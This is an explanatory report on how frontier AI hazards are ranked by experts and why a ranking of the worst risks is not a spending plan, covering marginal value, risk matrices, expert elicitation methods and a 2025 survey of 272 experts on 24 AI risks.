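# Ranking the Hazards of Frontier AI and Funding Their Mitigation

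## Why a list of the worst risks is not a spending plan

Frontier AI is a loose name for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and these abilities also create hazards. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack, before anyone has estimated how likely the harm is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts these hazards into three groups. Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliable answers to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. Systemic risks, such as job losses and the weakening of people's own judgement, come from the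 spread of AI through society.

Governments and businesses both want these hazards ranked. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 started the series that includes Bengio and colleagues' report so that institutions could act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of each risk. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites an international standard, ISO 31000, for the advice that effort should follow expected harm. That advice is wrong as a rule for dividing a budget, except in a special case.

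Foundations, governments and the AI companies themselves hold the budgets. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a table based partly on guesses, lists Coefficient Giving as by far the largest funder. Coefficient Giving, which draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025, and Manifund expects it to give about $1 billion in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, is second, at an expected $250 million. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in total in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), but that figure also covers life sciences, jobs and community programmes.

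Public and company money sometimes go into the same fund. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million to which OpenAI added $7.5 million. Its grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Companies also contribute computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company that divides its computing power among research to make models more capable, research to make them safer, and customers. A company that moves chips to safety research makes no payment, but its customers give up services, which is a cost. Resources for the Future's *Economics Clarifies Choices about Managing Risk* makes the same point about compulsory recycling, which takes households' time instead of money.

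### Two hazards and $100 million

A risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, meaning how large the harm would be if it happened. A hazard's expected loss is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its loss. A hazard with a 1% chance of costing $100 billion and a 10% chance of costing $5 billion has an expected loss of $1 billion plus $0.5 billion, or $1.5 billion. A mitigation is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm, including the research behind it. The marginal value of spending on a mitigation is the harm that the next dollar would prevent.

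Suppose hazards A and B would each cost $100 billion if they occurred. A funder has $100 million and could spend it on either.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the loss | 10% | 2% |
| Expected loss | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Cut in probability from $100 million | 0.1 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Expected loss averted | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Loss averted per dollar | $1 | $10 |

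A is five times as bad a risk as B, but spending the money on B averts ten times as much loss. The last two rows depend only on how far the spending moves each probability, not on where the probabilities start. The starting figures do limit how much loss can be averted. Work on B can't avert more than $2 billion, because that is B's entire expected loss. Ranking hazards by expected loss therefore ranks them by the most that mitigation could avert. This is enough to rule out spending $100 million on a hazard whose expected loss is $50 million, but not to decide where to spend the next dollar.

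Hammitt made this argument about environmental policy in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, writing that ranking risks is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for allocating resources to minimise risk. He draws three hypothetical risks as curves, each showing how much risk remains as spending rises. From the present level of spending, the curve falls most steeply for the smallest risk, then the largest, then the middle one. The next dollar should be prioritised in that order, which cannot be worked out from the sizes of the risks alone.

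Hammitt also describes a special case in which ranking risks by size does work. If the curves that start high also fall most steeply, the biggest risk is the best buy. This tends to happen when reducing people's exposure costs about the same for each risk. It does not happen in the example, where $100 million removes one hundredth of A's risk and half of B's. Anyone who uses a list of the worst risks as a spending plan is assuming that a dollar removes roughly the same share of every risk on it.

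B loses its advantage as spending on it grows. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives the usual reason: people take the best opportunities first, so later spending achieves less. Suppose the second $100 million spent on B cuts its probability by 0.5 percentage points, the third by 0.2 and the fourth by 0.05, while every $100 million spent on A cuts A's probability by 0.1 points. A funder should then spend the first $300 million on B and the next $100 million on A, where it averts $100 million of expected loss, compared with $50 million on B.

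That split averts $1.8 billion. Spending the whole $400 million on the worst risk would avert only $400 million. Dividing it in proportion to expected loss, with $5 for A for every $1 for B, would avert about $1 billion, which is better but still misses almost half of the available benefit.

The general rule follows from a swap. If the last dollar on A averts $1 of loss and the last dollar on B averts $5, moving a dollar from A to B gains $4. The funder can go on gaining in this way until the two marginal values meet. In symbols, let *x*ᵢ be the money that goes to hazard *i* and *V*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) the loss it averts. A funder with a fixed budget *X* wants the largest possible sum of the *V*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ), with the *x*ᵢ adding up to *X*. With falling returns, the best division satisfies

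*V*ᵢ′(*x*ᵢ) = λ for every hazard that receives money, and *V*ᵢ′(0) ≤ λ for every hazard that receives none,

where *V*ᵢ′ is the marginal value and λ is a single number common to all the hazards. A budget should equalise marginal value across hazards, in other words, and this is compatible with very unequal sums and very unequal remaining risks. The number λ is also what one more dollar in the total budget would avert. While it stands above $1, a funder who cares only about the dollar losses has reason to enlarge the budget.

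The rule depends on two assumptions, and both can fail. One is that returns fall from the start, but a small programme may achieve nothing until it reaches a certain size. In *Not by Risk Alone*, a critique of budgeting research by risk, Shifrin calls this size critical mass and observes that a programme below it might as well have had no funding. A funder then has to compare whole programmes, because the first dollar achieves nothing on its own.

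The rule also treats the hazards, and the measures against them, as independent. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, shows that working down a priority list fails to maximise the benefit when risk reductions are uncertain and correlated. For example, two projects might address the same hazard, each with a 50% chance of success, where either success would be enough. If both depend on companies opening their models to outside testers, they succeed or fail together, and funding both leaves the chance at 50%. Replacing one with a weaker project that has a 40% chance and doesn't depend on that access raises the overall chance to 70%. Cox recommends choosing a portfolio of projects, as an investor would, instead of taking items from the top of a list.

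### Size, tractability and neglectedness

Nobody can look up the marginal value of work on a frontier AI hazard, so funders try to build it from parts. 80,000 Hours multiplies three of them. Scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Solvability, which most funders call tractability, is how much progress a given sum would buy; 80,000 Hours measures it as the share of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve. Neglectedness is how little money and effort the problem already receives for its size, and it enters the sum as division by current spending:

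marginal value = scale × share solved by a doubling ÷ current spending.

Applying this formula to the two hazards requires one more assumption, that the world already spends $1 billion on A and $100 million on B. For A, an extra $100 million is a 10% increase that removes 1% of the risk, so doubling the spending would remove roughly 10%. That gives $10 billion × 0.10 ÷ $1 billion, or $1 per dollar. For B, an extra $100 million doubles the spending and removes half the risk, which gives $2 billion × 0.5 ÷ $100 million, or $10 per dollar. Both results match the table. The formula splits marginal value into three terms, and a ranking by severity and likelihood supplies only the first.

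Neglect is the easiest term to observe. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* notes that cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives roughly 100 times as much research money, or about twelve times as much per death. But a low budget can mean that other funders looked and found nothing worth funding. 80,000 Hours accepts this, and treats neglect as a good sign only where others have stayed out of a field for bad reasons.

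Tractability is the hardest factor to estimate, which gives some support to ranking hazards by size. Coefficient Giving now puts significantly more weight on importance than it did a decade ago, and somewhat less on tractability, because its staff found tractability difficult to assess over the medium term. Problems that looked hopeless in year two sometimes became tractable by year five. If estimates of tractability are mostly noise, a funder may do better to follow size, provided that hazards differ more in size than in tractability. The example doesn't meet that condition, because A is five times larger than B, but the same money removes a fifty times larger share of B's risk than of A's. Whether AI hazards resemble the example is an empirical question that a panel estimating only likelihood and severity cannot settle.

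### Hazards, mitigations and projects

Some of the confusion comes from people using the word "priority" for hazards, mitigations and projects alike. Loss of control is a hazard. Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model, is a mitigation. A named team's two-year plan to test one interpretability method, with a budget, is a project. Funders pay for projects, but Saeri and colleagues ranked hazards, and they state that they did not ask which mitigations work or how tractable each risk is.

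Other groups have started from the mitigations. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), more than 20 experts named the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective areas of work on AI security, where "cost" meant effort in a broad sense and not only money. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) arranges research by purpose, such as assessing risks or building trustworthy systems. Such lists are closer to a budget, but they do not match a list of hazards item by item, since one mitigation may bear on several hazards. Interpretability, for example, might help against both misuse and malfunction by giving a better view of a model's workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of that field, warns that overspending on it could leave systems less safe, and advises investors to estimate its marginal safety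 improvement against other uses of the same resources.

People rank hazards mostly as a shortcut, because ranking actions takes much more information. As Hammitt concedes, it requires knowing how well each measure works, what it costs, and what new risks it creates.

Another weakness of a list of the worst risks is that the ranking depends on how hazards are divided, and grouping them together helps them rank higher. In Hammitt's example, air pollution may rank high as a single item, but if it is split into ozone, particulates and carbon monoxide, some of these rank high and others low. 80,000 Hours describes the opposite bias in rankings by value per dollar, where a carefully chosen narrow problem such as malaria tends to beat a broad one such as global health.

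### From a ranking to a payment

Even a perfect ranking of mitigations does not fund any of them. *Comparative risk and public policy*, an account of how US states ranked environmental problems, treats ranking the problems and setting priorities for action as separate phases. At least four steps lie between a ranking and a payment.

The form of a ranking depends on why it was commissioned, and a ranking that suits one purpose may be of little use for another. Hammitt recommends that technical experts rank actions under strict rules of consistency when the goal is to divide money efficiently. If the goal is political consensus, he thinks elected representatives and the public must take part, and that it matters less whether they rank risks or actions.

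A list of the worst risks has to reach someone with authority over money, and the people who study priorities often lack that authority. Shifrin describes such a division in the US Congress, where environmental subcommittees examined research priorities while the appropriations committees controlled the funding.

A funder can spend money on a risk only if there are projects to fund. *And how do we fix it?*, an essay on AI safety grantmaking, divides the work into diagnosing what a field needs, turning that need into a concrete plan, and finding someone who can run the plan. It attributes the problem to the ordinary grant application, which asks one applicant to do all three. Funders also need skilled people to judge the applications. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an appeal for recruits, Coefficient Giving's staff say they expect to direct about $1 billion in AI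 grants in 2026 and are short of people to do it.

Finally, a spending plan needs someone who is answerable for the result. Bengio and colleagues define a risk register as a record of risks with their priority, their owners and the plans to mitigate them. A published ranking usually lacks owners. If no one has to explain why the top risk received no money, people can ignore the list without consequence.

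The cases from outside AI were chosen because they differ in which of these steps were in place. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rankings and budget concern what happens when one group ranks the risks and another controls the money. Britain's national risk register is the government's own list of civil emergencies, so the body that ranks them also has duties to prepare for them. Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic-waste sites, includes a risk score in its funding rules. In epidemic vaccines and particle physics, experts produced rankings for a funder who was already waiting for them. Physics involves no hazard, but it is a clear case of ranking projects against a budget. The report then examines how experts produce the AI rankings and how far anyone should trust the numbers, and ends with the foundations, governments and companies that pay for AI safety.

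## How an expert ranking is built and tested: the Carnegie Mellon method and its alternatives

In the 1990s, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy wanted a way to set priorities among different kinds of risk. According to Fischhoff and Willis in *Adolescent Vulnerability*, the ranking had to reflect the many ways in which risks differ, ensure that participants understood the facts, reveal the logic of their preferences, and allow comparison across government agencies. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University responded with the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks.

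The US Environmental Protection Agency ranked environmental problems in 1987, and dozens of states and localities later ran similar exercises. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) criticised these exercises in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* because the categories varied widely between them and organisers had not checked whether the results were valid or reproducible. To run such checks, the Carnegie Mellon team created the fictional Centerville Middle School, with 430 pupils and 22 risks, including bus accidents, food poisoning, lightning and radon gas.

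### From a list of hazards to a ranking

The organisers first decide what counts as one risk. For Centerville, they grouped risks by who was responsible for preventing them, so they listed school bus accidents, team sports and commuting by car as separate risks.

Next they choose attributes, the features on which participants will compare the risks, such as deaths per year. A complete list would overwhelm the participants, so the team shortened it. They dropped features that hardly vary between risks at a school, such as threats to national security, because these can't affect the ranking. They also drew on earlier surveys in which people rated many hazards on many features. Three factors explained most of the variation in those ratings: how well people understand a risk, how much they dread it, and how many people it harms. Two attributes can therefore represent each factor. For dread, the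 team used the greatest number of deaths in a single episode and the ability of pupils or parents to control their exposure. The final list for Centerville had 11 attributes.

Ecological hazards needed a new list of attributes. In *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2005), 125 laypeople rated 83 hazards on subsets of 39 attributes. The ratings reduced to six factors, among them harm to ecosystems, harm to humans, and loss of beauty.

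Fischhoff and Willis stress that the choice of attributes is partly a choice of values. Suppose one hazard kills ten 15-year-olds a year, who would each have lived another 65 years, and another kills twenty 75-year-olds, who would each have lived another 12. The second hazard is worse if participants count deaths (20 against 10), but the first is worse if they count years of life lost (650 against 240).

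The organisers then write a summary sheet for each risk in a standard format, with low, best and high estimates for the numerical attributes. In the sheet on bus accidents, most deaths occur among pupils getting on or off the bus, and the risk of a catastrophic accident is four to six times the national average because Centerville's buses use an expressway and cross a railway line. The sheets take a great deal of work, according to the team's progress report, *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* (Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck, 2000).

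The ranking then begins. In a typical workshop, which may last five or six hours, each participant reads the sheets and ranks the risks by overall concern, producing a holistic ranking. Participants also rank the attributes by importance, and the organisers use these answers to calculate a second, attribute-based ranking. Each person looks at where the two differ and may revise. Small groups then discuss the risks and agree on a joint ranking. Finally, everyone ranks the risks again alone and is free to dissent from the group.

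The last step is to report the results. The progress report argues that decision makers need a "thick description" of where participants agreed, where they didn't, and which risks are likely to cause trouble. An average alone can hide disagreement. In 2012, three groups of Americans used the method to rank ten homeland security hazards, and a terrorist nuclear detonation came fifth on average. The groups had ranked it first, third and sixth, because participants disagreed about whether such an attack was at all likely. An official who saw only the average ranking would take it for a middling risk.

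### What the experiments tested

In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) tested the method on 218 risk managers, who ranked the Centerville risks alone and in groups. The holistic and attribute-based rankings were reasonably consistent in both settings. The team took this as a sign that both procedures measure the same underlying idea of riskiness. The consistency is at least evidence that participants did not rank the risks at random. But it would not reveal an error on a sheet, because the same people used the same sheets for both rankings and the error would affect both.

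In *Ecological Risk Ranking* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2004), 23 laypeople ranked ten hazards in a fictional Midwestern county, using 20 attributes covering health, safety and the environment. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) describes a repeat in China, where five groups of eight or nine people ranked ten environmental hazards. The two kinds of ranking were consistent there too, and cultural differences did not substantially affect the results.

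Discussion made participants' rankings more similar. The table gives the average correlation between two participants' rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Risks ranked | Participants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centerville school | 218 risk managers | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Fictional county | 23 laypeople | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Chinese city | 5 groups of 8–9 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
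| US homeland security, group 1 | 26 laypeople in all three groups | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| US homeland security, group 2 | | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| US homeland security, group 3 | | 0.15 | 0.54 |

People may have converged because they learned something or because they yielded to group pressure. The researchers tried to distinguish these explanations by predicting each person's final ranking from that person's first ranking and the group's ranking. The group's ranking had the larger weight every time (0.65 against 0.29 for the school, and 0.84 against 0.17 for the county). Participants in the homeland security workshops gave the sessions an average score of 5.2 out of 6 for encouraging different points of view. This is weak evidence against group pressure, because people who yield to it don't always notice.

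The experiments show that careful people with good summaries produce fairly stable rankings. They could not test whether the rankings were accurate, because the school and the county were invented and there was no later harm to compare them with.

### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method guards against group pressure by keeping the experts apart. The research institute RAND developed it in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Experts read a briefing, then estimate a quantity on their own and write down their reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, and the experts revise their estimates. Three rounds typically take three to four months, which is one reason Lorenz and Fritz tested language models as panellists. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method for their survey of AI risks. The review *The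 Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015) names reduced social pressure as a major strength of the method.

Suppose five experts put the chance of some disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. The median is 5% and the mean is 11.6%. After reading each other's reasons, they move to 3%, 4%, 5%, 8% and 15%. The median is still 5%, but the mean has dropped to 7%. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the expected loss based on the median is $5 billion in both rounds, while the expected loss based on the mean falls from $11.6 billion to $7 billion. Using the median keeps one wild guess from distorting the result, but it also discounts the expert at 40%, who may know something the others don't.

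The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) brings back discussion among the experts, who each make a private estimate before and after it. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues), experts use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and they need not agree. For a quantity, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies in the range. Experts answer in that order because those who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

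An analyst has to convert the experts' ranges to the same confidence level before combining them. Suppose one expert expects 20 serious attacks a year, with a range of 10 to 40, and is 60% confident in that range. A simple way to convert it to an 80% range is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives about 7 to 47. If a second expert has a best guess of 30 and an 80% range of 20 to 60, averaging the two gives a best guess of 25 and a range of about 13 to 53.

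IDEA, unlike the Carnegie Mellon method, has passed a test of its accuracy against real events. From 2011 its developers used it in a forecasting tournament run for US intelligence agencies. Hemming and colleagues report that adding a single discussion stage to a standard Delphi process made answers more accurate. It is less clear whether this carries over to rare AI disasters, because a forecasting tournament needs questions that events will settle.

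*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies IDEA to AI by having experts estimate each parameter of a risk model at different levels of AI capability. Hemming and colleagues advise withholding background information until after the first estimates, since experts may anchor on any figures in it. The AI version instead gives experts the full model and background at the start. Experts can hardly estimate a parameter in a model they haven't seen, but seeing this material first may make their initial answers less independent.

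### Weighting experts by their record

Delphi and IDEA usually weight experts equally. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The analyst scores the expert's calibration, meaning how well these stated probabilities match the outcomes, and also how informative the ranges are, since a range can contain the true value just by being very wide. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but is often set to zero if calibration falls below a cut-off.

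Three hypothetical experts each answer ten test questions with equally informative ranges. The first expert's range misses the true answer once. The second's misses twice, both times because it is too high, and the third's misses six times, three on each side. If the remaining true answers fall about evenly on either side of the experts' medians, Cooke's statistical test gives calibration scores of about 0.68, 0.30 and 0.002. With a cut-off of 0.05, the third expert gets no weight, and the first two get about 69% and 31%. If the three experts put the chance of a disaster at 10%, 40% and 70%, the weighted answer is about 19%, compared with 40% for a plain average.

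Researchers have used Cooke's model to study Great Lakes fisheries and melting ice sheets. Its weak point for frontier AI is that the test questions have to resemble the real ones, and someone good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may have no special insight into loss of control.

### Choosing between pairs and adding up scores

In paired comparison, experts judge only which of two hazards is worse, which many find easier than putting a number on either. If 75% of them choose A over B, the odds for A are 3 to 1, and if 60% choose B over C, the odds for B are 1.5 to 1. A common statistical model, known as Bradley–Terry, multiplies these odds to predict that experts will choose A over C by 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time. If far fewer choose A when they compare it directly with C, a single scale of badness doesn't fit their judgments.

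The number of pairs grows quickly as hazards are added. Centerville's 22 risks make 231 pairs, and 24 AI risks make 276. Best-worst scaling saves effort by showing each expert four hazards at a time and having them pick the most and least serious, which gives the order within five of the six possible pairs. A simple score subtracts a hazard's "least" picks from its "most" picks and divides by the number of times it appears. A hazard that appears 20 times, with 12 "most" picks and 2 "least" picks, scores 0.5. Neither paired comparison nor best-worst scaling shows how large any hazard is, so a list of catastrophes could produce the same scores as a list of nuisances.

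Weighted scoring is closer to the attribute-based half of the Carnegie Mellon method. A panel scores each hazard on several criteria, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results. Suppose hazard X scores 2 for deaths and 8 for economic damage, while Y scores 6 and 3. With 60% of the weight on deaths, Y ranks first by 4.8 to 4.4. With 40% on deaths, X ranks first by 5.6 to 4.2. The order depends on the weights, and facts about the hazards can't settle what those weights should be.

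The scores may also be unsound. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that ranks such as 1 to 5 give an order but not distances, so adding or multiplying them has no defined meaning. Going from 3 to 4 might mean ten times as many deaths on one scale and twice the cost on another, yet the two steps count equally. Krisper gives an example from industry, failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers multiply scores for severity and other factors, including how easily they could detect a fault. A fault that is easy to detect can therefore get a much lower total even if it does just as much harm when it happens.

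### How a risk matrix gets the order wrong

A risk matrix is a grid with categories of likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a colour or a label, such as green for low risk and red for high. The World Health Organization uses such grids for public health emergencies, and many companies use them for a wide range of risks.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines the mathematics of risk matrices. One of its examples, which Krisper retells, uses a US military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both spills count as frequent, but an ounce counts as negligible in severity, so the first machine gets a medium rating and the second a high one. Yet five ounces an hour is 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times what the second machine spills.

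Such errors are most common when severe events are rare and mild ones frequent, which is often the case. In a simple example, likelihood and severity are each measured from 0 to 1, with values below 0.5 called "low" and values above 0.5 called "high". A hazard that is low on both is a low risk, and one that is high on only one of them is a medium risk. Likelihood in this example always equals 0.75 minus severity.

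| | Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard C | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| Hazard D | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |

D gets the higher rating with less than half the expected loss. On this line, the product is above 0.125 for all the low risks and below it for all the medium ones, so the matrix puts every such pair in the wrong order, whereas tossing a coin would get half of them right.

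Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why better colouring helps only up to a point. Hazards with equal expected loss lie on a curve, but the cells have straight edges, so the curve must cross cells of different colours. Cox therefore settled for modest requirements, mainly that everything in a red cell should be a bigger risk than anything in a green one. On a three-by-three grid, only one colouring meets them all: green along the bottom row and the left column, red in the top right corner, and yellow elsewhere. Even then, a hazard with a likelihood of 0.95 and a severity of 0.30 is green, although its expected loss of 0.285 is higher than the 0.16 of a yellow hazard with 0.40 for both.

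How often this happens in practice is a separate question. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) built a matrix for 12 infections that can pass through donated blood in Canada, in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* The more severe infections tended to be much rarer (a correlation of −0.81), the condition Cox warned about. The matrix still put the real infections in broadly the right order, although its green category covered a thousandfold range of risk. To produce an error, the team had to invent infections that fitted the trend in the data. The matrix rated two of these yellow, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, above a real infection, TT virus, which it rated green despite a risk of 3.

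Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that organisations should keep using matrices to start a discussion, but should not base decisions on the colours. Other practitioners have proposed repairs. Glen Alleman, commenting on Eight to Late's article, wrote that engineers on a crewed spaceflight programme define the five levels of each axis in specific engineering terms. Levine, whose work Vatanpour and colleagues review, recommends logarithmic axes, on which each step multiplies likelihood or severity by the same factor. Adding the two category numbers then approximates multiplying likelihood by severity. Ranking by this total would have prevented the error with TT virus, which scores 7 (sixth category for frequency, first for severity), while both invented infections score 6. Vatanpour and colleagues did use logarithmic axes, but they assigned the colours by judgment instead of by the totals.

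Krisper would replace matrices with ranges that analysts estimate in real units, then simulate the possible losses. That seems right where a panel has already given numbers for likelihood and severity, because sorting them into boxes only discards information. If the experts can distinguish little more than "rare" from "common", a matrix with tenfold steps loses much less.

### Splitting a category

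Hammitt's point about splitting up air pollution applies to every method here. Suppose a panel puts the expected loss from AI-assisted cyberattacks at $12 billion, from fraud at $9 billion and from biological weapons at $8 billion. Cyberattacks rank first. If the organisers split them into attacks on infrastructure ($7 billion) and data theft ($5 billion), fraud ranks first and the two kinds of cyberattack rank third and fourth, even though the expected losses are the same.

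Dividing a hazard into narrower categories can split its votes in the same way. If 40% of experts name cyberattacks as the worst hazard and 35% name biological weapons, dividing cyberattacks into two categories that get 20% each puts biological weapons first.

Carnegie Mellon groups risks by who can act on them, which partly solves the problem of how to choose categories. It gives the organisers a reason for their categories that doesn't depend on the result they want, and it makes each entry in the ranking useful to someone who can act on it. The approach works less well for causes that several harms share. Fischhoff and Willis give the example of low literacy, which contributes to many of teenagers' problems but isn't the main cause of any, so it may never appear on a list of harms.

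Reporting amounts as well as ranks also helps, because a reader can add $7 billion to $5 billion and get back the original $12 billion. This works only if the two categories don't overlap, since an attack that shuts down a hospital and steals its records could otherwise be counted twice. Ranks and colours can't be added up. The international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote lists this among the limits of matrices, because no set number of low risks makes a medium one. The problem is relevant to AI because the 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues ranked come from seven domains, two of them divided into six risks each and the others into only two or three.

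## The 2025 panel of 272 experts on 24 AI risks

In September 2025, researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech began asking experts how much harm each of 24 AI risks could do by 2030. Saeri and colleagues published the results in June 2026. The survey uses the same scale for biased hiring software and AI-designed weapons, so it looks like a funder could use the results to divide a budget.

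### How the panel worked

To join, an expert needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. The 272 panellists came from 37 countries, though 79% of those who gave a location were in North America or Europe. Of the panellists, 102 worked for universities, 12 for governments and 9 for frontier AI companies.

The researchers invited 826 people by email or through colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other panellists volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. A low response rate can bias the results if worried people are more likely to reply. For example, if the fifth who replied put the chance of some catastrophe at 20% and the rest would have said 5%, the average for everyone invited would be 8%. Saeri and colleagues accept that their volunteers may be more concerned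 than other experts, but they can't tell from their data by how much.

The 24 categories come from the AI Risk Repository, in which Peter Slattery and colleagues sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. Some categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs in both "weapons and cyberattacks", which covers deliberate use of AI to do harm, and "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or a system acting against its users' aims.

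The survey followed the Delphi method, with rounds in September, October and November 2025. The feedback between rounds included charts of the group's answers and AI-written summaries of the comments. Before each new round, the researchers filled in each expert's earlier answers, which saved effort but also made it easy to leave an answer unchanged. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts (79%).

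For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five severity levels according to how likely they thought each level was. The researchers defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear in the table.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
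| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Under the instructions published by MIT FutureTech, experts had to rate an outcome involving several kinds of harm at the highest level that any of them reached. An event that costs $100 billion and kills nobody therefore counts as catastrophic. None of the ten kinds includes harm to AI systems, so the paper's charts leave out the AI welfare category, and its authors warn against reading that category's low scores as a judgment that AI welfare doesn't matter.

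Experts filled in the scale twice, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they are doing but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address those risks.

### Working out a mean severity

The paper ranks risks by mean severity, which is the average of the five levels weighted by their probabilities. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example. If a risk has a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic, its mean severity is

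0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55.

This average can hide the outcomes that matter most. One panellist put the chance of substantial harm from AI discrimination at 70%, severe harm at 30% and catastrophic harm at zero, which gives a mean of 3.3. A hypothetical second expert who chose 25% minor, 40% substantial, 15% severe and 20% catastrophic would have the same mean.

The difference is clearer in dollars. If a typical minor loss is $100,000, a substantial one $10 million, a severe one $1 billion and a catastrophic one $100 billion, the first expert's expected loss is about $0.3 billion and the second's is about $20 billion, more than 60 times as much. Krisper's objection to arithmetic with ranks applies because each step on the scale multiplies the loss by about 100, and nobody can convert a mean severity back into an expected loss.

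### Five near-ties and 18 possible catastrophes

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
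| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Competitive dynamics means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. Power centralisation means that AI concentrates wealth and power in a few hands.

The scores for first and fifth place differ by only 0.05 points. False information would have tied for first if each expert had moved five of the 100 points they assigned to it from "severe" to "catastrophic". The intervals for the chance of catastrophe also overlap. These intervals show how much the averages might shift with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't account for any error that most of the panel shared.

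The panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, calls this "incredibly worrisome" and says that such risks would be intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. The paper makes a similar comparison, citing guidelines on dam safety. If the estimates are right, these comparisons are a good argument for acting on all 18 risks, but they don't rank them, because a tolerability limit only separates tolerable risks from intolerable ones. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it. The interval for false information already includes values above and below 10%.

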